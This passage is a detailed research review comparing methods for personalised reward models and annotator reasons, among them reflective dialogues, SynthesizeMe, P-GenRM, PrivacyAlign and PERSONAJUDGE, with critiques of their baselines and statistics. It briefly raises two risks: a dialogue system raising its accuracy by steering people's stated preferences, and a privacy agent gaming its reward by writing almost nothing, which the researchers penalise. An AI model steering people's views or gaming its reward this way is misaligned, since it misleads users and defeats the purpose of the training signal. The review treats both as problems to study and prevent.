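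CAPO might learn more about values from preference data. Suppose two annotators both choose the friendly chat in the example about the neighbour and the cat. The first writes "I wouldn't threaten a neighbour over a cat", and the second writes "The neighbour is probably old and lonely". Training a model to prefer the first reason when imitating the first annotator would teach it something about that person's objection to threats, along with their writing style.

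To find out whether the model had learned the objection, a developer could train three versions on the same person's past choices:

| What the model learns from | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Choices only | How much the choices reveal without any reasons |
| Choices and the person's own reasons, rewritten in a uniform style | Whether the content of the reasons adds anything |
| Choices and other people's reasons for the same choices, rewritten in the same style | Whether any sensible reasons would help as much |

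The test would use new subjects, such as a message to a tenant who is late with the rent, and pairs in which only one response makes a threat. The responses in each pair should match in length and format, and the model should not see the person's reason for the choice it has to predict. If the version with the person's own reasons predicted their dissenting choices better than both other versions, it would have learned something about their values that their past choices didn't show.

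None of these experiments makes that comparison. The CAPO study trained on labels and explanations together, and Sorensen and colleagues used ratings without reasons. Four annotators would also be too few to show that the method works for minorities in general. Community Alignment has thousands of annotators but an average of only about 29 written reasons each, roughly a tenth of the number used to train each adapter in the CAPO study.

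## Reflective dialogues: a separate reward model for each person

A developer who has only a few of a person's reasons can still question that person about them. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) had a language model ask the questions, then gave the whole conversation to another language model to predict how that person would judge new cases. They call the second model a verbal reward model because the information about the person is in a written prompt instead of trained weights. An earlier paper on the same experiments, *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024), gives more detail.

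### From a conversation to a reward model

The participants judged the behaviour of simulated agents, not chatbot responses. In the first study, 21 people watched a blue agent move around a grid of apples and garbage and decided whether it behaved respectfully. The grid contained four orchards, each owned by a different agent. In the second study, nine people decided whether a self-driving car in an unavoidable accident should stay on course or swerve. Either choice would harm somebody, and the possible victims differed in age, number, species and other ways.

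The system first sorts a large pool of clips into groups of similar behaviour and shows the person a typical clip from each. The person says whether the agent was respectful and explains why in one to three sentences.

Next, a language model reads these explanations and guesses what the person bases their judgments on. It might write that the person seems to care whether the agent stays in its own orchard, and suggest also considering whether the agent picks up garbage or steals apples. The person replies and can revise the earlier explanations.

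The system then looks for a new clip that it finds hard to judge. It calculates its uncertainty about each clip from the probabilities it gives to the two possible answers:

$$U = 1 - |p_{\text{respectful}} - p_{\text{disrespectful}}|$$

A clip with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has an uncertainty of 0.2, while one with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 has an uncertainty of 0.9, so the system would ask about the second clip. Both stages can be repeated, but the studies limited each participant to one round of each.

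To score new behaviour, a language model receives the conversation, a description of the environment and a text version of the clip, then answers 1 for respectful or 0 for disrespectful. The 2025 paper reports using GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old, so a current model might do much better.

### Four explained examples against thirty labels

After the dialogue, each participant labelled the same 50 scenes. Blair and colleagues used 20 of these to test the reward models. They used the other 30 to train small neural networks, one on each person's labels and one on everybody's labels together. They also tested a verbal reward model without the reflective part of the conversation.

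For the respect task, the table gives balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on respectful and disrespectful clips so that guessing scores 50%.

| Reward model | Training data | Respect | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal, with reflection | 4 or 6 explained examples | 68% | 65% |
| Verbal, without reflection | Explained examples only | 59% | 53% |
| Neural network for each person | 30 labels | 59% | 79% |
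| Pooled neural network | 630 or 270 labels | 48% | 77% |

Reflection raised accuracy by 9 percentage points on respect (95% confidence interval 5 to 13) and by 12 points on the car task (4 to 27). With 20 test scenes, a 12-point gain is between two and three more scenes predicted correctly per person.

On the respect task, the dialogue did better with four explained examples than ordinary training did with 30 labels. On the car task, the personal neural networks did much better than the dialogue, but they had the advantage of a prepared list of 26 numbers describing each scene. When they worked from pictures instead, the personal networks scored 67% and the pooled network 77%. A caption in the 2024 paper says the dialogue system "consistently outperforms other approaches" on the car task, which is wrong for networks trained on 30 labels. Both papers plot the networks' accuracy with fewer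 labels but state figures only for 30.

Counting examples also understates how much time the dialogue took. Participants in the car study spent about 18 minutes on the dialogue and 12 minutes labelling 50 scenes. At that speed, 30 labels take about seven minutes, so a developer could have had the more accurate model in less than half the time the dialogue took. On the respect task, the dialogue took about 16 minutes, while 30 labels would take about eight.

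Blair and colleagues argue that the pooled network failed on respect because people define it so differently. But participants agreed more often than chance, so there was a shared pattern to learn. If half of all labels had been "respectful", the reported level of agreement would mean that the majority's label matched at least 67% of individual labels. The real labels were lopsided, so 67% is only a guide. The pooled network may have done badly because its 630 labels covered very few scenes. Everyone labelled the same 50, so pooling added more opinions about those scenes but no new scenes.

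A pooled verbal model would have been a fairer comparison. The researchers could also have given each person's reward model another person's dialogue. If accuracy had hardly fallen, the benefit would have come from general ideas about respect that any thoughtful conversation contains.

### Why the gain may not come from reflection alone

Participants labelled the test scenes after the dialogue, and some had changed their minds by then. Several said in interviews that the system's suggestions had led them to reconsider what respect meant. Suppose someone at first cares only about orchard boundaries. The system mentions garbage, and the person decides it matters and labels the 50 scenes with that in mind. A model that has only the earlier explanations will get some of these labels wrong, even if it described the person correctly at the time.

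Part of the nine-point gain may therefore arise because people changed their views and only one of the two models received information about the change. The car study offers some evidence against this. Only one of its nine participants revised their explanations, compared with seven of 21 in the respect study, yet the gain was at least as large. Blair and colleagues conclude that reflection helps people communicate even when their views are fixed, though with nine participants that conclusion is tentative.

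The two papers also differ in how they describe the baseline, the model without reflection. According to the 2024 paper, it received only the explanations people gave before the reflective questions. The 2025 paper says its examples also included clips that the system had found hard to judge, which people explained after reflecting. If the 2024 description is correct, the full system may have benefited from extra examples as well as from reflection. If the 2025 description is correct, the baseline would also have benefited somewhat from reflection, and the true gain could be larger than reported.

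### How much people differed, and who was left out

Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two raters, was 0.336 for respect and 0.460 for the car task. The explanations show where some of the disagreement came from. The researchers found 12 features that people used to judge respect. One participant considered only whether the agent stayed in its own orchard, while three used seven features each. Some thought entering a neighbour's orchard was acceptable if the neighbour had done it first.

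Only one pair of participants used exactly the same features. On average, two participants shared 36% of the features that either of them used, compared with 46% on the car task. The researchers had explained the rules of each environment in detail to rule out different assumptions about how it worked. Hidden context is therefore a less likely cause of these differences, although participants could still have imagined different relationships between the agents.

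Both papers start from the concern that pooled feedback suppresses minority preferences, but neither reports whether personal models work better for the people who hold them. Both report accuracy averaged over participants. Because everyone labelled the same scenes, the researchers could have identified the dissenting labels and the people who gave most of them, then tested the models on those. Balanced accuracy doesn't test this, because it gives equal weight to the rarer label, and someone who often disagrees with the majority may choose the rarer label for some scenes and the more common one for others.

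All 30 participants were from one university and aged 18 to 39. Blair and colleagues acknowledge that the results may not extend to more varied groups.

### Uncovering a preference or creating one

Blair and colleagues hold that people construct their preferences in new situations, using reflection to turn general values into specific judgments, so there isn't always a ready-made answer for the system to find. For example, someone may value respect without ever having considered what it requires of an agent collecting apples on a grid.

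*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) makes the opposite assumption, that each user has a hidden reward function and that each choice shows which response the function scores higher. On this view, a dialogue measures something that existed before the conversation started. If the person's answers change, the measurement has either improved or gone wrong.

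The difference matters because a system can become more accurate at predicting people's judgments by influencing them. If a language model suggests picking up garbage as a criterion to everyone, it may persuade some of them to use it, which would make their labels easier to predict. People with unusual definitions could move towards the common ones, raising both agreement and accuracy. The researchers didn't collect labels before the dialogue, so nobody can check whether this happened.

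A person who had never thought about garbage may sincerely prefer the new definition rather than simply give in to the suggestion, and at least one participant considered the system's suggestions and kept their original view. To test whether the dialogue helps people discover their preferences or influences them, a developer could suggest garbage to half the participants and stolen apples to the other half, then have them label scenes again a month later. If each group still judged by the feature suggested to it, the dialogue would have helped to create their preferences.

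### Letting people correct the model's guesses

The model can also guess a person's reasons and ask whether it is right. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, tested this with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films. They wanted to solve the problem of attributing a choice to the right features. When a student picks Brown University over Penn State, we assume that class sizes mattered and alphabetical order didn't, but a standard reward model lacks the common sense to make that assumption.

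The researchers first ask a language model for reasons to choose each option in 100 pairs. The model condenses these reasons into ten dimensions, such as privacy and tradition for the dilemmas, or humour and suspense for the films. It then compares options on each dimension, and the researchers use these comparisons to find the direction in an embedding that corresponds to that dimension.

Each participant made 20 choices. In two of the three conditions, the screen showed three inferences after each choice, such as "You prioritize moral integrity". One group could accept or remove each inference, and the other could adjust it on a five-point scale. The researchers then fitted each person's weights θ by minimising

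$$-\sum_t \log \sigma(s_t\, u_t \cdot \theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2 + \frac{\mu}{2}\lVert\theta - \bar\theta\rVert^2$$

Here *u* is the difference between the two options on the ten dimensions, and *s* is 1 if the person chose the first option and −1 if they chose the second. The first term is the Bradley-Terry model, and the second discourages large weights. The last term pulls the weights towards θ̄, the profile implied by the person's corrections. With a higher μ, the model relies more on what people say about themselves relative to what they choose.

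The table shows, in percentage points, how much the corrections improved predictions of a person's choices. The researchers chose the settings by cross-validation after the experiment, so the table also gives the results with the settings they used during it.

| Task and type of correction | Settings chosen afterwards | Settings used live |
|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas, accept or remove | +4.5 | +1.8 |
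| Dilemmas, five-point scale | +2.3 | +1.1 (not significant) |
| Films, accept or remove | −0.7 (not significant) | +0.1 (not significant) |
| Films, five-point scale | +2.6 | +0.5 (not significant) |

Even the largest gain is less than one choice in 20. The corrections helped most when the model had seen only a few choices, which is when a developer would need them. But Wojtowicz and colleagues describe θ̄ as an average over every trial on which a dimension appeared, and don't mention leaving out the correction that followed the choice being predicted. Including that correction would have given the model a clue to the answer.

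Restricting the model to the ten dimensions had a larger effect than the corrections. It improved accuracy over ten random directions by 8.1 points on dilemmas and 6.8 on films. Ten unnamed directions chosen by a standard statistical method did about as well on films and somewhat worse on dilemmas.

In every condition, participants preferred the summaries that included their corrections. Their approval was a poor guide to accuracy, because even people who accepted or removed inferences about films preferred these summaries, though their corrections didn't improve accuracy at all.

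Participants could correct only what the model had generated, and had no box for adding their own reasons. None of the ten dimensions for moral dilemmas is about fairness or harm to other people. The researchers report average accuracy, so we don't know how well the dimensions suited people with uncommon values.

### Inferring reasons from past choices

SynthesizeMe works from a user's past choices, without asking them anything. A language model looks at pairs of responses, guesses which one the user preferred and explains why. The system discards explanations that led to a wrong guess, then keeps the set that best predicts some of the user's other choices. From these it writes a persona, a short description of the user, and adds a few of the user's most informative past choices.

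Ryan and colleagues tested the method on users of PRISM and Chatbot Arena. They kept only pairs on which five LLM judges often disagreed, so every method scores low. On PRISM, personas alone lowered a 70-billion-parameter LLM judge's accuracy from 54.4% to 53.8%, a difference well within the margin of error. Past choices alone raised it to 57.8%. The smaller judges gained a little from personas, but for the largest judge at least, the written explanation added nothing useful to the past choices it was based on.

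The researchers checked the personas against what PRISM participants had said they wanted from a chatbot. GPT-4o-mini judged that 56% of the personas from the largest model matched their own user's statement, while 46–47% matched a random user's. Many personas were apparently general enough to suit almost anyone.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *P-GenRM*, trained a model to write a new persona and a weighted list of criteria for each prompt before scoring the responses. During training, the model earned rewards for predicting the user's choice and for covering the criteria that the user had stated or that a language model had generated. They compared it with other methods on the same PRISM test, using a Llama model with 8 billion parameters:

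| Reward model | Accuracy on PRISM |
|---|---|
| LLM judge with no information about the user | 52.0% |
| LLM judge with SynthesizeMe | 54.7% |
| Pooled Bradley-Terry | 63.3% |
| Pooled Bradley-Terry with SynthesizeMe | 62.8% |
| P-GenRM | 65.3% |
| P-GenRM, averaging several sets of criteria and similar users | 68.1% |

The pooled model uses no information about the individual, yet it beats the personalised judge by almost nine points because it was trained on thousands of comparisons. Personalisation is worthwhile only if it improves on the pooled model's score, and P-GenRM's basic version does so by two points.

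A smaller experiment in the same paper tested whether users' own statements help predict their choices. With no personal information, OpenAI's o3 model predicted PRISM users' choices correctly 62.4% of the time. Adding the user's description of how an AI should behave raised this to 64.2%, and adding an inferred persona instead raised it to 64.0%. Combining both with the user's ratings of qualities such as factuality and creativity gave 66.2%. Stated and inferred reasons seem to complement each other, but the users' statements were general and did not explain particular choices.

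Zhang, Lin and colleagues also checked accuracy for small groups of users. They sorted users' inferred preferences into clusters, measured accuracy in each, and averaged the results, giving each cluster equal weight. The average was 65.2%, almost the same as the overall figure, and individual clusters ranged from 58% to 75%. They take this as evidence that the model doesn't favour majority personas.

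The check is better than an overall average, but it groups people by similar personas, not by whether they disagree with the majority. A small cluster may consist of people who have an unusual interest in philosophy but vote like everyone else. The smallest cluster had only 18 test samples, too few to tell 58% from 65%.

The most accurate version also reintroduces some pooling by adding the average score based on the user's own history to the average score based on similar users' histories, with equal weight. If response B scores one point higher on the user's own criteria but A scores two points higher on similar users' criteria, the model chooses A. Relying on similar users alone reduced accuracy to 57.7%.

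### One system for everybody

A personal assistant can follow its user's reward model, but a self-driving car can't follow both its passenger's model and those of the pedestrians in front of it if the models conflict. Blair and colleagues suggest that separate models would at least make the compromise explicit, since a developer could choose a rule for combining them. They leave the choice of rule to future work and point to social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into a decision.

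Suppose ten people's models score three replies to the woman whose neighbour feeds her cat. The third reply is a firm but polite note.

| Reply | Score from each of seven people | Score from each of three people | First choices | Average | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern letter | 10 | 0 | 7 | 7.0 | 0 |
| Friendly chat | 5 | 10 | 3 | 6.5 | 5 |
| Polite note | 9 | 4 | 0 | 7.5 | 4 |

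The stern letter wins if people vote for their favourite, the polite note has the highest average, and the friendly chat wins if the rule is to protect whoever is worst off. Even with perfect models of all ten people, the developer would still have to decide which rule to use.

The last two rules also require scores that are comparable between people. Blair and colleagues' models return only 1 or 0, so averaging them gives only the share of people who approve. The probabilities behind those answers measure how sure the model is, not how much the person cares. If Bradley-Terry scores are fitted separately to each person, someone who chooses very consistently gets larger reward gaps, and would have more influence on the average than someone who cares just as much but chooses less consistently.

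Mistakes in the individual models also distort the result. Suppose seven people prefer A, three prefer B, and each person's model is right 68% of the time. On average, 4.3 of the ten models would choose B, including 2.2 that belong to people who prefer A. A rule that gave extra weight to the apparent minority would therefore give about half of that extra weight to people who agree with the majority.

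## PrivacyAlign: annotators' reasons inside a training reward

A developer can use written reasons without building a separate reward model for each person. When several people have explained their judgments of the same case, one LLM judge can read all the explanations before scoring new responses to that case. *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber et al., 2026) used this idea to train AI agents that search files, read records and send messages for a user.

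PrivacyAlign argues that human judgment partly defines what counts as a privacy violation, because what an agent may share depends on who is asking, who will read it and what people expect.

### Two drafts of the same message

The dataset has 1,350 scenarios generated by language models, each with two versions of the agent's final action, usually an email or a workplace message. The researchers recruited 599 annotators through Prolific. Each annotator judged up to six scenarios, and together they produced 3,516 annotations, or about 2.6 per scenario.

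In one scenario, an aid worker asks the agent to email a logistics officer a list of households that need urgent rations, with their family sizes and registration numbers. Response A sends exactly that. Response B adds notes from a medical screening, including signs of severe malnutrition in two children. All three annotators preferred A.

For each of two responses, A and B, annotators tick one box if it leaks sensitive information and another if it omits something relevant, and describe each problem in at least six words. They then choose between the responses on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, and give a reason of at least 12 words. One annotator listed the medical details that B leaked and explained that A "only shares operational data".

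Hidden context should cause fewer disagreements here than in most preference data, because each scenario specifies who is writing, who will read the message and whom it is about. Annotators still disagreed, especially about omissions, for which kappa was 0.12, compared with 0.56 for leaks. Omissions were rarer, which tends to lower kappa, but Tamber and colleagues note that even careful people differ over which missing details matter.

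The form discouraged annotators from favoring usefulness over privacy. Annotators had instructions to put privacy first when choosing, and saw a warning if they preferred the only response they had marked as leaking. They could dismiss the warning, and some might do so for a considered reason, such as thinking the logistics officer should know which children are starving so that their food arrives first. But the dataset probably understates how many people would accept a leak in exchange for a more useful message.

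### A second look at the responses

After annotators submit their labels, preference and reason, the page shows a comparison written by a language model. It lists the information in each response and points out what appears in only one. The researchers told the model not to judge what was private or relevant. They also warn annotators that the comparison may be wrong and encourage them to disagree with it. Annotators can then change any of their answers before saving.

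Showing annotators a list of contents takes less work than having them argue with each other to catch misreadings, and it puts less pressure on anyone to give in. If someone adds a leak label after reading that B mentions a mother's job loss, they probably overlooked it at first. If they read the same list and keep their answer, they probably noticed the job loss and don't mind the agent sharing it.

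The share of answers that changed would therefore give a rough idea of how much disagreement comes from oversights, but Tamber and colleagues' description of the annotation page doesn't include the number of changes.

*Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (2025) offers a loose comparison. People decided whether to allow access requests, then saw a language model's decisions. In the 611 cases where the two decisions differed, they agreed with the model 49% of the time. This rate was 60% when they had allowed access and the model was stricter, but only 27% when they had denied access and the model was more lenient.

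Annotators probably revised their labels less often in PrivacyAlign, because a list of the private details in a response should change fewer minds than a verdict. The revisions may still have been just as lopsided, since such a list gives annotators more reasons to add a leak label than to remove one.

A completed form published with the paper shows why the first answers are worth keeping. In its scenario, a health administrator wants to email an assistant principal about a boy's failed vision test. The annotator marked response B as leaking because it copied in the school nurse, and wrote that the boy and his mother might not want the nurse to have the information. But the story says the nurse had asked the administrator for medical clearance. The annotator may have missed that sentence, or may believe that an agent should never add a recipient the user didn't name.

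The machine-written comparison also mentions that B copies in the nurse, so without the annotator's first answer, nobody can tell whether the annotator noticed this independently or took it from the comparison.

### Auditing the reasons

Tamber and colleagues then used a language model to audit every explanation. It scored each explanation from 1 to 5, identified which response it argued for, and looked for contradictions with the boxes the annotator had ticked. It also checked each factual claim against the story and the responses. The researchers told the model to check the annotator's work without deciding which response was better. They manually reviewed annotators who had written poor explanations and removed some of them.

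The audit looks for two of the problems that written reasons might reveal, misreading and carelessness. Here is how its rules would probably apply to the four reasons in the example about the neighbour and the cat:

| Reason for choosing B | Probable result |
|---|---|
| "I wouldn't threaten a neighbour over a cat" | Marked down as one-sided, since it discusses only A |
| "A tells her to call the police" | Flagged as a false claim |
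| "The neighbour is probably old and lonely" | May be flagged as a false claim, since the prompt doesn't say so |
| "More detailed" | Flagged as empty |

The audit would catch the misreading and the careless comment. But it might treat the guess about the neighbour's age as another misreading, and it could give a low score to the only reason that clearly expresses a value, because people who hold a firm principle may see no need to compare the responses in detail. The rules also flag reasons that concern only style, such as length or politeness. That makes sense for privacy, but in ordinary preference data they would flag some of the most common grounds for disagreement.

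### Two ways to score a draft

During training, the agent writes four drafts of its final action for each scenario. A judge or reward model compares all six pairs of drafts and scores each comparison from −2 to 2. Training then makes drafts that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

An agent could avoid leaks by writing almost nothing, so the researchers penalise drafts shorter than half the average word count of the scenario's two original responses. If these average 120 words, a 60-word draft loses nothing, a 30-word draft loses two points, and an almost empty one loses nearly four.

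Tamber and colleagues compared two ways of scoring the pairs. In the first, the annotation-conditioned reward, an LLM judge reads the user's instruction, the information available to the agent, the two original responses and everything each annotator wrote about them. It then compares two new drafts, writes a sentence or two that refers to the annotations, and gives a score. The judge is instructed to treat the annotations as guidance, to keep in mind that annotators may disagree or be mistaken, and to use its own judgment as well.

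The judge is a frozen copy of the model the researchers are training, so the agent can't improve by imitating a more capable judge.

The second way is to train a reward model on the annotators' votes. A clear preference counts as 2 or −2, a slight one as 1 or −1, and a tie as 0. The reward model learns to predict the average vote and the share of annotators who saw a leak in each response. Its training doesn't use the written reasons, and it scores new drafts without the original responses or any annotations.

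As with other pooled labels, the average hides dissent. The judge that reads the annotations receives each annotator's opinion separately, so it could at least detect an objection and the reason for it.

### What the trained agents did

The researchers tested the agents on 200 scenarios held back from training. They call a response clean if it neither leaks sensitive information nor omits anything relevant. These are the results for Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, a small open model from NVIDIA:

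| Reward used in training | Leaks | Omits | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 56.1% | 53.4% | 19.1% |
| Matching lists of allowed and forbidden text | 38.3% | 61.5% | 21.9% |
| Reward model trained on votes | 27.8% | 62.4% | 26.1% |
| Judge that reads annotations | 28.6% | 51.2% | 32.6% |

Training with the annotation-reading judge also produced the highest share of clean responses for two other small models. For Qwen3-4B, the share was 27.3% with the judge and 25.8% with the trained reward model. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 28.1% and 18.4%. OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.5 gave clean responses 63.2% of the time without this training.

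The advantage of 6.5 percentage points on Nemotron amounts to 13 of the 200 scenarios, which would be weak evidence on its own. It is more convincing because the order was the same in all three models. The annotations contain useful information, because using the same small models as judges without the annotations made the agents worse.

### Why the better result may not come from the reasons

The two rewards differ in at least five ways:

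| | Judge that reads annotations | Trained reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Sees annotations of the same scenario when scoring | Yes | No |
| Sees the two original responses when scoring | Yes | No |
| Uses labels for omitted information | Yes | No |
| Uses written reasons | Yes | No |
| Learns from annotators' choices on other scenarios | No | Yes |

No experiment in the paper or its appendices gives the judge the labels without the reasons. The result therefore shows that a judge does better with annotations for the scenario it is evaluating, but not that it needs the annotators' reasons.

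The use of omission labels could explain much of the difference. Nemotron leaked about equally often under the two rewards, but it omitted relevant information 11 percentage points less often when trained with the annotation-reading judge. With that judge, the two Qwen models omitted information 8 and 10 points less often, while one leaked more and the other leaked less. Tamber and colleagues had left omission labels out of the reward model's training because annotators marked omissions only 16.7% of the time, compared with 57.6% for leaks.

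The instructions may also have contributed. Suppose one draft leaks a bank balance and another leaves out the date of an event. An annotator who follows the instruction to put privacy first should prefer the second draft. Under its own instructions, the judge must call a tie if each fault makes its draft unacceptable. A reward model trained on the annotators' choices would therefore learn to accept omissions more readily than the judge does.

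The agent trained with that reward model may be doing what annotators were told to prefer, but it scores lower because a response counts as clean only if it avoids both faults. If so, the judge does better partly because it departs from the annotators' priorities.

Even with the same instructions and labels, the descriptions of leaks could account for most of any gain. If an annotator has written that B leaks malnutrition measurements, the judge only has to look for those measurements in a new draft. In the rations example, the annotator's longer explanation mostly repeats the description of the leak. To isolate the effect of the reasons, a developer would need to compare a judge that sees only the ticked boxes, one that also sees the descriptions, and one that sees everything.

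### Agreement that could hide dissent

The final scores come from GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which also read annotations before judging. The agents had not seen the test scenarios in training, so they couldn't have learned those annotations. But the judges in training and testing use similar instructions and the same kind of evidence, which may favour the annotation-conditioned reward.

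Two outside benchmarks avoid this problem because their scenarios have no PrivacyAlign annotations. On PrivacyLens, training with the annotation-conditioned reward lowered Nemotron's leak rate from 49.3% to 38.3% and slightly raised its helpfulness. The trained model also disclosed fewer private items on CIMemories, which tests how agents use stored memories. Tamber and colleagues treat these results with caution because language models decided what counted as private. They tested only the annotation-conditioned reward, so the results don't establish whether it works better than the reward model trained on votes.

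Tamber and colleagues justify using judges that read annotations mainly by showing that these judges agree with each other more. Across four judges from OpenAI and Google, average kappa rose from 0.47 to 0.71 on leaks and from 0.25 to 0.44 on omissions when the judges read the annotations. Without annotations, the judges also didn't see the two original responses, so some of the improvement may come from seeing examples of how others had handled the scenario.

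Higher agreement could mean that the judges took a dissenting annotator's reasons into account or that they all overruled that annotator. Suppose two annotators say an email to a school shouldn't mention a mother's job loss, and a third thinks the school could help the family if it knew. Without the annotations, two of the four judges call the mention a leak and two don't. With the annotations, all four side with the majority. Their agreement is now perfect, but it would also be perfect if all four had sided with the third annotator.

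The researchers also compared the judges with their own careful labels, which they call gold labels, on 60 responses from 30 scenarios.

| What the judge could read | Kappa on leaks | Kappa on omissions |
|---|---|---|
| No annotations | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| Annotations of the other response | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| Annotations of both responses | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| No judge, only the annotators' majority vote | 0.62 | 0.39 |

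If the judges were using reasons to tell sound objections from mistakes, they should do better than a vote that ignores the reasons. They did better on omissions but not on leaks, even after reading what annotators had written about the response they were judging. With only 60 responses, the differences between the judges and the vote could easily be chance.

The gold labels can't show how the judges treat dissent either. If an annotator objects to a disclosure that the researchers consider acceptable, a judge gets credit for ignoring the objection, whether it came from a misreading or a stricter view of privacy.

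Tamber and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They say that annotators differ in their privacy intuitions, values, effort and ability, and that this variation "may be a property of the problem" and not just noise. They add that neither their labels nor their reward can exactly match any individual's preferences, and that a single reward can hide legitimate disagreement. They also warn that the agents may give too little weight to groups missing from the study's pool of English-speaking, university-educated annotators.

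A researcher could learn more by looking only at the scenarios that divided annotators and measuring how often the judge agrees with the minority, with and without the reasons in its prompt. If it agrees with one annotator against two who missed a sentence in the story, it is using the reasons to correct an error. The judge's comments on the annotations might help identify such cases, although a language model's explanation may not reveal what determined its score.

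### Predicting the choices of people who disagree

To find out whether reasons help represent dissenting annotators, a researcher would need to run the same judge with and without a person's reasons and test it on choices that person made elsewhere. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this experiment, but uses response pairs from the Anthropic dataset instead of privacy scenarios.

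Thirty-two professional annotators took part. 21 worked on helpfulness and 21 on harmlessness, with some doing both. Each judged 100 pairs per task, choosing A, B or neutral, then watched a replay of their session and explained their decisions aloud. A language model read one to eight of a person's past judgments and predicted that person's choices on 60 other pairs. The table gives the averages across four language models.

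| What the model knew about the annotator | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| Past labels | 48.9% | 50.1% |
| Past labels and spoken reasons | 50.5% | 53.7% |
| Past labels and a log of clicks and mouse movements | 45.7% | 49.2% |

Adding the reasons improved accuracy by 1.6 percentage points on harmlessness and 3.6 on helpfulness. In the main comparison, He and colleagues report a significant advantage for reasons over the mouse log, but not over labels alone. Annotators took nearly five minutes per pair to give reasons and less than one minute to give a label.

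Their results on dissent are less encouraging. When an annotator disagreed with the consensus, the system predicted that person's exact label 36.7% of the time on harmlessness and 36.0% on helpfulness. He and colleagues point out that a model that always predicts the consensus would score zero on these labels. But random guessing among the three options would score 33.3%, only slightly below the system. These results are for the system as a whole, so they don't show whether the reasons helped.

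People who often disagreed with the consensus were also harder to predict overall. Across all labels, the system did not clearly beat a rule that always predicted each person's most common answer. That rule works well for someone who usually answers "neutral", even without modeling their values.

PrivacyAlign's data might support a first version of the missing experiment. If the public dataset shows which annotations came from the same person, a researcher could give a judge five of that person's annotations and ask it to predict the person's sixth choice. Five may be enough, since accuracy in the study by He and colleagues barely improved beyond four examples. The researcher would run the judge once with the written reasons and once without, and report its accuracy on dissenting and majority choices separately.

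If a fifth of the choices were dissenting, as in the study by He and colleagues, there would be about 700 of them. That is enough to detect an improvement of five or six percentage points, but effects as small as those in the table above could go unnoticed. With 200 people making 60 test choices each, about 2,400 choices would be dissenting, enough to detect an improvement of about three points.

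Some people may also struggle to put their reasons into words. *CIDER* (2026), a dataset for predicting individuals' privacy preferences, assumes that people form their personal boundaries through experience and find them hard to describe unaided. If so, a person's past choices may be more informative than their explanations, and the version of the judge without reasons could do just as well.

Success on this test would not settle whose preferences the agent should follow. An email about malnourished children affects the aid worker who requested it, the officer who reads it and the families it describes. The annotators don't belong to any of these groups, and the families might not agree with any of the others.
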